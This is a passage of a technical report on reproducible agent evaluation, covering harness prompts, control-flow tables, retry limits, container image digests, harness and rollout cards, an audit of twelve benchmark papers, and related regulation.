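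Error messages and reminders appear only when something triggers them, such as a plan that is not a numbered list. A release should therefore include the triggers as well as the wording. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux security agent whose harness sends a short reminder whenever the model replies without a tool call. The release includes this reminder, but in a configuration file separate from the folder of system prompt templates.

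A summarisation prompt controls what information remains available to the model after the harness shortens the history. Gemini CLI has its own prompt for this step. The language models that Mason used as reviewers flagged that its design would lose data, and Google later patched a symptom of the problem.

The agent receives final-turn instructions when its budget is nearly gone. A typical one would be a message that one step remains and the agent must submit its answer now. In Wang and colleagues' medical study, harnesses often differed in whether the agent answered at all, so a single such line could plausibly change a score.

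### Templates and rendered text

A template is the text the developer wrote, and the rendered text is what the model received after the harness filled in the blanks and chose which sections to include. For some agents the two are nearly the same. The system prompt of OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, is a plain text file in a public repository. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from code at run time, with feature flags that switch sections on and off. That code is also public, but Mason had to write a program to assemble the prompt. He turned on every flag to get the largest version, which may not match the prompt used in any particular evaluation.

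The format of a prompt can affect scores even when its content is the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the conversation history in BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. One sent separate messages and formatted them with the chat template, the model's own format for marking where each message begins and ends. The other pasted the same history into a single user message. On tasks with several turns, separate messages scored about 6–8% higher with three Qwen models. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added another 2–5% for reasoning models. These results are averages over three random seeds, because changing the seed alone could shift scores on such tasks by about 3%. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be different for larger ones.

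For these reasons, an evaluator should publish the fully rendered text of at least one run along with the templates. The templates are still needed because a single run contains only the messages it triggered. In the calendar run, for instance, the planner's first reply was a valid list, so the format error never appeared. Normann and colleagues released their templates and one full transcript for each of their 12 test scenarios, with the system prompt, every reply and every tool result. If a company hosts the model, it applies the chat template on its own servers, so the evaluator can publish the request but not the exact string that the model received.

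### Changing only the system prompt

Normann and colleagues also measured the effect of the system prompt alone by rerunning their benchmark with three system prompts while keeping the tools, the user instruction, the nudge and the sampling settings fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for isolating one component.

The study used the detailed prompt throughout. The budget prompt added an instruction to be efficient and a short checklist to complete before using tools. The minimal prompt kept only the task, the access rules and the condition for success. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded within 20 rounds. Each score is based on 240 runs.

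| Model | Detailed | Budget | Minimal | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no extra training | 42.1 | 25.4 | 21.7 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised training | 80.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised and reinforcement training | 90.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.4 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 5.4 |

The untrained Qwen model succeeded almost twice as often with the detailed prompt as with the minimal one. Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 60 narrowed its spread across prompts only to 16.3 points. The budget prompt added guidance, but the model scored 16.7 points lower with it than with the detailed prompt. A reader could not have predicted this effect from a description of the two prompts.

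The other three rows are compatible with little or no effect. At success rates near 80%, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The fully trained model also scored 93.3% in the main experiment and 90.0% in this audit with the same detailed prompt. That 3.3-point change is as large as the full spread of its scores across prompts.

The choice of prompt still affects the paper's main comparison. The two stages of training together raised the success rate by 48 points with the detailed prompt and by 67 points with the minimal one, so readers need to know the prompt to interpret the size of the gain. The gain may be larger with the minimal prompt because training taught the model a procedure that the detailed prompt already supplies.

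Two other studies also found that system prompts have large effects. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions about multi-turn tasks to the default system prompt on BFCL, which helped Qwen3-4B at least as much as reinforcement training typically does. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* reports odds ratios of 2.17 to 5.38 in favour of more elaborate system prompts when GPT-OSS-20B writes Java.

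### What control flow includes

Much of what can go wrong in control flow is not visible in the nodes and edges. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks for building agents and traced 783 of them to the logic that connects the steps. About a quarter of these faults, such as a route to a step that does not exist, could be found from the nodes and edges alone. The rest came from how the steps behaved, in graphs that looked sound. The reports concern broken software, not benchmark scores, but the same details determine what a working agent does.

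Chen and colleagues define a workflow as

$$W = (V, E, \Sigma, \kappa, \lambda)$$

- $V$ is the set of steps.
- $E$ is the set of edges, each with a kind, such as passing data or choosing a branch.
- $\Sigma$ is the shared state, a set of named fields that steps can read and write. Each field has a merge rule for simultaneous writes.
- $\kappa$ gives the kind of each step, such as an agent, a router or a human approval.
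- $\lambda$ adds behaviour that the arrows cannot show, such as which inputs a step must have before it runs.

Merge rules matter when steps run in parallel. In an example from NVIDIA's agent toolkit, several branches wrote summaries to one shared list that had no merge rule. Small batches worked, but with larger batches, branches could finish in the same round, and then either one summary silently overwrote another or the run crashed. In another project, a step that should have waited for two branches ran twice. A release therefore needs to include the rules for how results merge and whether the next step waits for every branch.

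A published description of a retry limit must include the number, what uses up a retry, and when the count resets. Chen and colleagues found a project in which the count of a sub-agent's failures kept resetting, so a run could never reach the limit. Someone who read only the number would have misunderstood how the agent worked.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state from which an interrupted run can resume. If an evaluator resumes runs after a crash, readers need to know whether the retry and step counters continue or start again, and whether the harness changed in between. The harness matters because one program in the study resumed from a checkpoint that belonged to a differently shaped graph.

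Stopping rules have to cover failure and exhaustion as well as success. In one incident, a verification step always sent the work back to an analysis step, and the loop had no exit. The run cost $47,000 in model calls instead of less than $50. In another project, the graph included a reviewer, but the final revision went out without its approval.

Transition conditions are clearest when written as rules that a program could apply. The database agent in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. After checking a query, the agent executes it if there is no error, retries if there is an error and attempts remain, and otherwise fails.

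### The calendar agent as a table and a file

The earlier description of the calendar agent omitted several of these rules. The table adds them with example values: two retries for a badly formatted plan, two returns from the checker, and 60 model calls in total, including retries. Within each state, the harness tests the conditions from top to bottom and follows the first one that holds.

| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
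|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Always | Set plan retries to 2, returns to 2 and calls to 60 | Plan |
| Any, before a model call | No calls left | Record "out of calls" and submit the files as they are | End |
| Plan | Reply is a numbered list | Store the plan | Work |
| Plan | Any other reply, retries left | Use up one retry and send the format error | Plan |
| Plan | Any other reply, no retries left | Record "no plan" and submit the files as they are | End |
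| Work | Reply requests tools | Run them in order and add the last 200 lines of each result to the history | Work |
| Work | Reply reports completion | Compute the changes to the files | Check |
| Work | Any other reply | Send a reminder to use a tool or finish | Work |
| Check | Verdict is "accept" | Record "accepted" and submit the files | End |
| Check | Any other reply, returns left | Use up one return and add the objection to the worker's history | Work |
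| Check | Any other reply, no returns left | Record "rejected" and submit the files anyway | End |

The same rules fit in a short file that a program can read:

```yaml
start: plan
state: {plan_retries: 2, returns: 2, calls: 60}
before_model_call:
  - {if: calls == 0, set: {status: out_of_calls}, next: end}
  - {set: {calls: calls - 1}}
nodes:
  plan:
    prompt: planner.txt
    routes:
      - {if: is_numbered_list(reply), set: {plan: reply}, next: work}
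      - {if: plan_retries > 0, set: {plan_retries: plan_retries - 1},
         send: format_error.txt, next: plan}
      - {set: {status: no_plan}, next: end}
  work:
    prompt: worker.txt
    tools: [read_file, edit_file, run_command]
    routes:
      - {if: has_tool_call(reply), do: run_tools, next: work}
      - {if: reports_done(reply), do: compute_changes, next: check}
      - {send: no_action.txt, next: work}
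  check:
    prompt: checker.txt
    history: fresh
    routes:
      - {if: verdict(reply) == accept, set: {status: accepted}, next: end}
      - {if: returns > 0, set: {returns: returns - 1},
         send: objection.txt, next: work}
      - {set: {status: rejected}, next: end}
  end: {submit: current_files}
```

If the harness reads and follows this file, the agent has a prompt graph in Macedo's sense. A release still needs the code behind each function the file names, as well as the text files. For example, the rule that cuts each result to 200 lines is inside `run_tools`, and the code in `is_numbered_list` determines whether a plan with bullet points counts.

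### How a retry limit changes the score

A paper might describe this agent in one sentence as a planner that breaks the task into steps, a worker that carries them out, and a checker that returns the work if it finds a problem. This description matches the table but doesn't specify whether the checker can return the work once or ten times.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that attempts are independent, and that the checker never makes a mistake. With at most $k$ attempts, the agent fails only if every attempt fails, so its chance of success is

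$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$, the success rate is 50% with one attempt, 75% with two, and 87.5% with three. Two evaluators could therefore use the same model and publish the same description but report scores 37.5 points apart, because one allowed no returns and the other allowed two, for a total of three attempts.

What happens after the last rejection can also matter. Suppose now that the checker rejects all incorrect work but also half of the correct work. It then accepts a correct solution with probability 0.25 per attempt and rejects the work with probability 0.75. If the harness submits the third version regardless of the verdict, the success rate is

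$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.75^2 \times 0.5 \approx 71.9\%$$

If the harness submits only accepted work, the final 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the rate falls to about 57.8%. The prompts, the model and the retry limit are the same in both cases.

Real attempts are not independent. A worker may repeat its misreading of the task, which makes a retry less useful, while a specific objection, like the one about the year 1900, may make it more useful. A checker can also end the run too early by approving bad work. If it accepts all correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, the success rate after three attempts is 78% instead of 87.5%. The formula cannot predict a particular agent's score, but it shows why the release has to state the limit.

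### Five forms of release

| Form | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The roles and their rough order | Limits, exact conditions, exceptions and prompt text |
| Diagram | The nodes and the arrows drawn | Conditions, changes to state, merge rules and omitted arrows |
| Pseudocode | The order of steps, the loops and the places where limits apply | The values of symbols, the prompt text and the contents of named steps |
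| Exported graph | The connections that the framework has on record | Code inside nodes and routers, and routes chosen at run time |
| Full source at a fixed commit | The harness code and any prompts stored with it | The settings used, text from outside the repository and the rendered prompts |

Diagrams can omit arrows as well as conditions. An overview diagram by Pearson and colleagues leaves out the shortcut for low-risk cases in a human review workflow to save space. The caption mentions the omission, but without that note, readers could not tell from the diagram that a path was missing.

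Pseudocode is better at showing where limits apply. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding pipeline in an 18-line algorithm that marks which steps call a model, which run a script and which run in parallel. It also marks each point where a script checks a model's output and can send it to a repair agent, at most $k$ times. But the algorithm doesn't give values for $k$ or for $\beta$, the number of functions to process, so a reader needs another source to learn how many repairs the harness allows.

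A graph exported from the software avoids the errors people make when drawing one by hand, but it can still omit routing code. In LangGraph, a developer can attach a router, a function that picks the next step, and list its possible destinations separately in a path map. Chen and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in an agent from LangChain, a related framework. The router sometimes returned the model step, which the default path map did not include, and the run crashed. A graph exported from that path map would have had no arrow for that route.

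The routing logic can also be inside a node. *AgentFlow* (2026) points out that LangGraph's `Command` object updates the shared state and names the next step in a single instruction, so part of the control flow may be in the body of an ordinary function. Even an exported graph with every arrow may show that the checker leads to the worker or to the end, but not that the choice depends on `returns > 0`.

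Full source at a fixed commit (one identified version of the repository) contains these conditions, limits and merge rules. It is the most complete of the five forms, but it does not show which settings the evaluator used, as the Gemini CLI flags illustrate, or the run's machine image and budgets. A transition table is still useful alongside the source because it makes the rules quick to read. If the two differ, the source is the more reliable record of what ran.

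### Extracting a graph from source

Software can recover part of such a table. The tool in *AgentFlow* reads an agent program's source code and builds three graphs over the same nodes. One links each agent to its prompts, model and tools, another records control flow, and the third records data flow. The tool in *Agentproof* (2026) instead reads the workflow object that a framework has built. So does Chen and colleagues' analyser, Apsis, which never runs the workflow. Reading the built object helps because the developer's settings have already taken effect.

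Extraction still involves guesswork. The tool in *Agentproof* infers a LangGraph node's type partly from its name, and it marks an edge as conditional only if the framework does. When Apsis cannot work out an edge in advance, it treats the edge as unsafe. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but it does not show a reader where the run would go.

The tests of Apsis give some idea of how much each kind of information helps in finding bugs. On 135 known bugs, CodeQL, a general-purpose code analyser, found about 7%, because the workflow appears in the source only as a series of ordinary function calls. An extended version that could read exported graphs found 17%. Apsis found 50% with checks on structure, including data types, and 84% when it also used the behaviour of the steps. Chen and colleagues also asked three language models to look for the bugs, and the models found 77% to 88% of them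 but flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected workflows as faulty. Asking a model to explain an unfamiliar harness is therefore a poor substitute for a transition table from its developer.

### Harnesses without a fixed graph

A free loop has almost no graph to export. One node calls the model, another runs the tools, and an arrow leads back to the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes explicit state machines as easier to reason about and test than such implicit logic. That may be a good reason to build a state machine, but an evaluator has to publish the harness that produced the score, even if that harness is a loop. Pearson and colleagues recommend a loop for simple tool use that needs no saved state or human approval.

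For a free loop, the code and the prompts together are the specification, since the prompts contain much of the procedure. Ark's system prompt, for example, includes an instruction to prefer files and searches already listed in the history. The model may not always follow this instruction, whereas a developer could enforce the same rule in the calendar agent with a condition in the table.

The loop's conventions also need to be stated, even if the code is short. In Normann and colleagues' harness, several tool calls in one reply run in parallel and count as one round, so a limit of 20 rounds allows more than 20 commands. Publishing all of this can be quite easy. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in one thin loop and put the loop's prompts, tools and session mechanics in an appendix.

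Other systems build a different graph for each task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSteer*, trained a small model to design a workflow one edit at a time, which a second model then executes. Each node has an operator, such as Plan, Test or Review, along with parameters and a prompt, and the designer can rewrite that prompt as it works. Let $\tau$ be the designer's sequence of edits and $G_\tau$ the graph that results. The probability of answer $y$ to task $q$ is an average over the possible designs:

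$$P(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[P_{\text{exec}}(y \mid G_\tau, q)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the designer and $P_{\text{exec}}$ describes the executing model's answers when it runs that graph. A single published graph can explain one run but not the overall score. To repeat the evaluation, a reader needs both models, the designer's prompt, the library of operators and the code that turns edits into a graph. To explain a single run, the reader also needs that run's graph, which contains the prompts the designer wrote.

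## What else must be stated before a run can be repeated?

A reader who has an agent's prompts and source code still does not know which tasks the agent attempted, on what kind of machine, under which limits, or how many attempts the score covers. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe comparing two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, they still could not tell which score to cite. One report used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The official loop had also received a new version tag in the meantime, so it was unclear which version had produced the official score.

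### Tasks and grader

A benchmark's name does not identify the exact tasks in a run, because maintainers correct tasks and tests after release, and evaluators often run only some of the tasks to save money. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, WebArena (web browsing) has 812, and OSWorld (desktop software) has 369. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, a full run with an agent costs thousands of dollars per model. Running a subset is reasonable, but the choice affects the score. For example, an agent that solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones scores 55.6% on a subset where 39% of the tasks are easy, and 64% on a subset where 60% are easy.

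Zhang and colleagues documented the task subset for their three-by-three grid well. They drew the 100 tasks with a stated random seed and kept roughly the full set's mix of difficulty levels. They also count the ordered list of task identifiers as part of the experiment's artifact. That list is the most reliable record, because a seed reproduces the sample only with the same sampling code and the tasks in the same original order.

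The grader can change too. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, give the example of a task description that omits a file path the grader later expects. An agent can fail such a task by saving correct work in the wrong place. If the maintainers repair the task, scores rise although no agent has improved. In the calendar example, a new hidden test for the year 1900 would lower scores, because files that passed last month would fail today. A release should therefore identify the exact version of the grader and, if the grader is a language model, include its identifier and instructions.

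### The machine and its image

An agent's commands run on a particular operating system with particular libraries, and a different library version can make a test pass or fail whatever the agent did. Memory and processor limits also matter, and Anthropic has advised scepticism about small gaps on coding leaderboards until evaluators document and match them, as He, Zhou and colleagues note in *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (2026), an unreviewed preprint. Network access can change what a task tests, because an agent with access can install a missing package or perhaps find the published fix for an old bug, instead of relying only on what the evaluator put on the machine.

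Evaluators usually package the files and libraries as a container image, a stored copy of a filesystem that anyone can start on their own computer. They often refer to the image by a repository tag, such as `calendar-env:v1`, but the owner can later assign the same tag to a different image. Anyone who follows the old instructions will then get the new image without warning.

A content digest avoids this because it comes from the image itself:

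$$d = \text{SHA-256}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image's manifest, a short file listing the digest of each layer of files in the image. SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number, its digest. If one byte in a layer changes, that layer's digest changes, so the manifest and $d$ change too. Nobody knows how to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. A reader who downloads an image by its digest can recompute $d$ and confirm that the image is the one the evaluator used.

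The instructions for building an image are not a substitute for its digest. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, publishes its build file and build command, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the digest will vary from one local build to the next. This often happens because a build downloads whichever package versions are current that day. The evaluator should also archive a copy of the image, because the digest can't restore it if the owner deletes it. The network rules and memory limits need their own entry, because they apply when the container starts and are not part of the image.

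### Limits, model settings and attempts

The step limit probably explains some of the disagreement between studies of harness effects, as the comparison of Zhang and colleagues with Liu and Han suggested. The effect of a time limit is less obvious because it depends on how quickly a provider's servers respond. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, an attempt took an average of 48 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 308 seconds with Kimi K2.6. They limited each step to 120 seconds and did not report a limit on the whole attempt. A limit of five minutes per attempt would have cut off far more of Kimi's runs than GPT's, and the gap would have looked like a difference in ability.

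The context cap is the largest amount of text that the harness sends in one call. It determines when compaction starts or when the history no longer fits. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness allowed about 200,000 tokens, roughly six times the cap in the other two harnesses. A separate cap usually limits the length of each reply, and if it is too low, it can cut off a tool request partway through.

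A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Providers offer aliases such as "gpt-4o" and can point them at a newer version, so two papers that name the same alias nine months apart may report results for different models. A dated identifier is more precise, and the run dates let a reader check for changes the provider announced later. For a model with public weights, the evaluator should also name the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Engines differ in how they handle stop markers and batches of requests, and over many steps a small difference can change the course of a run.

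Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. The main one is the temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At zero, by convention, the model always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues used each provider's default settings. That is a sensible way to test a model as users experience it, but the defaults may have changed by the time someone reruns the test.

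The same run records can also produce very different scores. A reporting rule is the procedure that turns run records into a published score. Suppose an agent attempts every task three times and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The average over all attempts is 40%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the score is

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 78.4\%$$

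If at least two of the three must succeed, it is

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 35.2\%$$

A paper that reports only "accuracy" could mean any of these.

Cost helps to interpret a score because it shows how much computation the run used. The harness's effect on cost depends on the model, as in Liu and Han's tests. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, moving from the minimal to the full harness cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third, from $34.19 to $23.05 for 200 attempts, but raised GLM-5.1's by 71%, from $12.54 to $21.39. Token counts also help to check a reproduction, since a rerun that gets a similar score but uses twice as many tokens probably differs in some setting. Prices change, so a dollar figure should be reported with the rate used and its date.

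### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much of this information twelve well-known papers contain. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model answers each question without tools. For each paper, the auditor read the text and the project's repository and scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). A paper's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the fields that apply to it. The table gives the mean score for each field.

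| Field | What it covers | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, engine, sampling, attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
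| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest, although several gave a repository tag. None reported the cost of running the models. AgentBench, a benchmark with eight environments, came closest by giving an approximate number of model calls, but the auditor scored its cost field as absent. AgentBench had the highest overall score of the agent papers, 0.70, partly because it counts its failures by type in each environment.

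The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20:

- **Identity, 0.5.** It states the number of tasks and explains how the tests decide success, but it gives no version for the data or the grader.
- **Harness, 0.** It tests models with a prompt template and lists no tools, no stopping rule for an agent and no image.
- **Inference, 0.5.** It states that every model used greedy decoding and produced one patch per task. The engine, seed and date are missing.
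- **Cost, 0.** It reports the computing time for training its own model, but not the cost of the evaluation.
- **Failures, 0.** It discusses typical mistakes without counting them.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that another auditor might have marked the harness field as not applicable, since the paper predates most work on agent harnesses. The score would then have been 0.25.

Some of the other scoring decisions are hard to reconcile. AgentBench received full marks for inference settings although it also omits the engine, seed and date. MBPP, a static benchmark of short programs, received full marks for cost because it reports training compute, while SWE-bench received nothing for the same kind of information. The paper also attributes part of the gap between the two groups to the harness field, which only agent papers have. Its own table contradicts this, because the agent papers' mean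 falls slightly without that field, from 0.38 to 0.36. The gap comes from benchmark identity, cost and failure counts, and cost contributes less if training compute doesn't count.

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench. The sample contains papers that introduced benchmarks, so the audit does not measure how well later papers describe the agents they test. The scores measure how fully an experiment is described, not whether it is correct, so a careful experiment can score low and a flawed one can score 1.0. The finding about digests is the most reliable because it requires little judgement.

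Every zero in the audit reflected a missing detail rather than a false one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore think harnesses should write these details to a file automatically after each run. They released a file format for this and patches of about 30 lines each that add the feature to two open-source harnesses.

### Three versions of a harness card

A harness card is a structured statement of how a harness was configured for a given result. Zhang and colleagues organise theirs in seven layers:

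- **Execution:** the runtime, sandbox, file and network access, and limits on steps and time.
- **Tool:** the tools, the format of their descriptions, and how the harness reports errors.
- **Context:** the cap, the order of material, and the rules for summarising, retrieving and remembering it.
- **Scheduling:** the loop, and the rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and rolling back.
- **Observability:** the logs and checkpoints, and whether someone can audit a failure afterwards.
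- **Verification:** output checks, self-checks, tests and detection of anomalies.
- **Governance:** permissions, the handling of secrets, and points where a human has to approve an action.

He and colleagues propose a similar document called HarnessCard, with nine required fields and two recommended ones. Their review of 63 papers, benchmarks, engineering notes and protocols motivated the proposal. Durable instructions and constraints were a main subject in 10 of the 25 notes and technical documents, but in only 5 of the 38 papers and benchmarks. They chose the works themselves, so these numbers do not describe the whole literature.

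The file format from the twelve-paper audit serves much the same purpose, but the three proposals cover different things.

| Information | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No field | Required | Text or hash |
| Context management | Detailed | Memory and summarising policy | No field |
| Control flow | Loop, retries, stopping, rollback | Roles, routing, retries, rollback | Stopping rule |
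| Environment | Runtime, files, network | Sandbox; setup recommended | Image digest |
| Model and sampling | No field | Name, version, decoding | Also engine, seed and date |
| Tasks and grader | Evaluation entry point | Task set, success criteria, number of runs | Version, subset, grader version |
| Cost | No field | Cost logging | Tokens, calls, time and dollars |
| Permissions | Detailed | Detailed | No field |

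Zhang and colleagues' card covers the harness's behavior most thoroughly, but it has no field for the prompts, even though changing only the system prompt moved one small model's score by 20 points in Normann and colleagues' test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's format covers the conditions around the harness best but includes little about what happens during a run. HarnessCard is the broadest, but it allows vague answers. Its coding agent example, which is meant to show the expected level of detail, lists "bounded retries" without a number, so the entry could describe an agent with one retry or one with ten.

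A reader with two completed cards can see which conditions differ between the scores and decide whether comparing them is fair. The card also shows where to look in the code. A leaderboard could use the entries to group results with the same tasks and harness.

A card is still a summary and cannot replace the code. In Zhang and colleagues' filled-in card for their full harness, the context entry lists a cap of 32,000 tokens, a summary of old steps, and retrieval of the five best matches by BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. A programmer could build many different harnesses from that description. The tool entry mentions "task-relevant tools" without naming them. Their longer specification adds details such as how many recent steps the harness keeps in full, but reproducing the exact behaviour would still require the source code.

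A card can also contain wrong values. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program finds missing fields and entries of the wrong type, but it would accept a temperature of 999. A harness that writes its own card during the run avoids copying errors, although a bug in that code could still record the wrong value.

### A card for the calendar agent

The card below describes the planner, worker and checker using fields from all three proposals. The values are invented, but the limits match the earlier transition table.

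| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Calendar benchmark, version 1.2, all 100 tasks |
| Grader | Hidden tests at commit `7be21f0`, no partial credit |
| Environment | Image `sha256:91c4…` (full digest in the release), 2 processors, 4 GB of memory |
| Permissions | Commands can change only the project folder and have no network access |
| Harness | Code, prompts and graph file at commit `c03d9aa` |
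| Roles | Planner, worker and checker use the same model; the checker starts with a fresh history |
| Tools | `read_file`, `edit_file`, `run_command`; the model sees the last 200 lines of each result |
| Context | 128,000 tokens, no summarising; the run ends if the history exceeds the cap |
| Limits | 60 model calls, 2 plan retries, 2 returns, 120 seconds per command |
| Model | `example-model-2026-08-14`, through its developer's service, 14–15 September 2026 |
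| Sampling | Temperature 0.2, other settings at the provider's defaults, 4,096 tokens per reply, no seed available |
| Attempts | 3 per task; the score is the average over all 300 |
| Score | 186 of 300 passed, or 62.0% |
| Failures | 61 accepted by the checker, 29 rejected after the last return, 15 out of calls, 6 over the context cap, 3 without a valid plan |
| Cost | 41.2 million input tokens and 2.9 million output tokens; $55.70 at $1 and $5 per million |

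Completing the context field shows that the earlier transition table has no rule for a history that outgrows the cap. According to the failure counts, the checker approved 61 of the 114 failed attempts, so a better checker might help more than a higher limit on model calls. But the card does not contain the checker's instructions, so a reader would have to open the prompt file and the run records to learn why the checker missed those errors.

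### A nearly complete package

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) released most of what this kind of card describes. The study tested whether one agent or several workers did better at deciding how value-added tax applies to a sale, often between two countries. Each design attempted each of 40 invented cases five times, and additional experiments brought the total to 4,400 runs.

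The release contains the harness code, all the prompts, the cases with their correct answers, the rule program that produced those answers, the raw record of every run, and the scripts that turn the records into the paper's tables. An appendix gives the dated model identifier, the temperature, the limits on tokens, time and retries, the dated prices, the commit of the rule program, and a hash of the dataset. The provider did not accept both a temperature and a top-p value (a second sampling setting) in the same request, so Santos left top-p at its default. The provider also offered no seed, so Santos used the repeated attempts to estimate chance variation.

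The paper also prints a hash for each worker's prompt, so a reader can see that the two-worker and three-worker designs used the same prompt for the final steps. Comparing hashes can also reveal mistakes. In one experiment, a single agent was supposed to run with a longer, tuned prompt, but Santos had skipped the tuning step and the harness used the original prompt without warning. A card filled in by hand from the plan would have recorded the tuned prompt, but comparing the hashes would have shown that the supposedly tuned prompt was identical to the original.

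Santos discloses two other defects. In one, the harness did not pass the invoice amounts to the worker that had to calculate the tax. That worker received them only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them, so the two-worker design failed every case that depended on an amount. After the repair, Santos reran the main experiment, and the two-worker design tied for the highest accuracy, 83.0%. The release includes the superseded runs, so readers can examine what went wrong.

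The package's appendix of fixed settings does not list an image digest. This matters less here than in a coding benchmark, because the agents only look up entries in fixed tables, but a change in a software library could still affect a rerun. Santos points out that a successful rerun would confirm the pattern only for this implementation. Someone who wrote a new harness from the paper's description might get a different result.

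### Who requires any of this?

Existing laws and official frameworks, several of which El Filali and Bedar reviewed, require evaluation without specifying what to report about a harness. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act is binding and requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not define those protocols. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which El Filali and Bedar take to imply repeatable evaluation. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

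In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its Measure 2.1 calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and evaluation tools. An evaluator could reasonably count the harness as one of those tools, but the framework does not specify how much detail to give. El Filali and Bedar see a good reason for this, since detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Without such rules, though, an evaluator could follow the framework and still omit the retry limit or the image digest.

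Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared several reporting documents that researchers already use and found that none fully describes an agent run. Model cards describe a trained model, datasheets describe a dataset, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist concentrates on training, and BetterBench assesses the benchmark. The three harness-specific formats from 2026 are more detailed, but they are proposals that nobody has to follow.

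Benchmark maintainers could change this without waiting for a regulator. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a completed file with each score, check its format and display which fields the submitter disclosed. Maintainers could do this without running any model. They could also reject submissions that lack a grader version, an image digest or the number of attempts.

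## What do run records show that code cannot?

The calendar agent's released code contains the checker's instructions but not its replies. Run records store what the agent read, did and produced in each attempt. A reader needs them to find out why the checker accepted 61 faulty solutions, for example, whether it overlooked the century rule or never received the changed file.

Running the released harness again would produce new evidence but would not explain the old runs, because the model's replies vary and other conditions may have changed since. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists several that can change, including the provider's service, the model's numerical precision, the tool interfaces and the software libraries. Rerunning long tasks can also be expensive, as with the $90 attempts by Li, Yang and colleagues. Short tasks cost far less. In *Mind the GAP* (2026),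 Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for some 17,500 tests of whether agents misuse their tools.

Run records take up relatively little storage space. In Masters and colleagues' format, a run of τ-bench, a benchmark of tool use in conversations with users, takes up about 91 kilobytes. A run of MAESTRO, a suite of multi-agent systems with many timed steps per run, takes up about 4 megabytes.

Other researchers can use released run records to answer new questions about the same runs. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks to find out why the best agents had become hard to tell apart. On ALE-Bench, the contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. The pass mark had hidden the differences, so the benchmark did not necessarily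 need harder tasks.

### What a rollout card contains

A rollout is a run, and a rollout card is a bundle of records that an evaluator publishes with a score. Unlike a harness card, it includes what the agent did and how the evaluator scored it.

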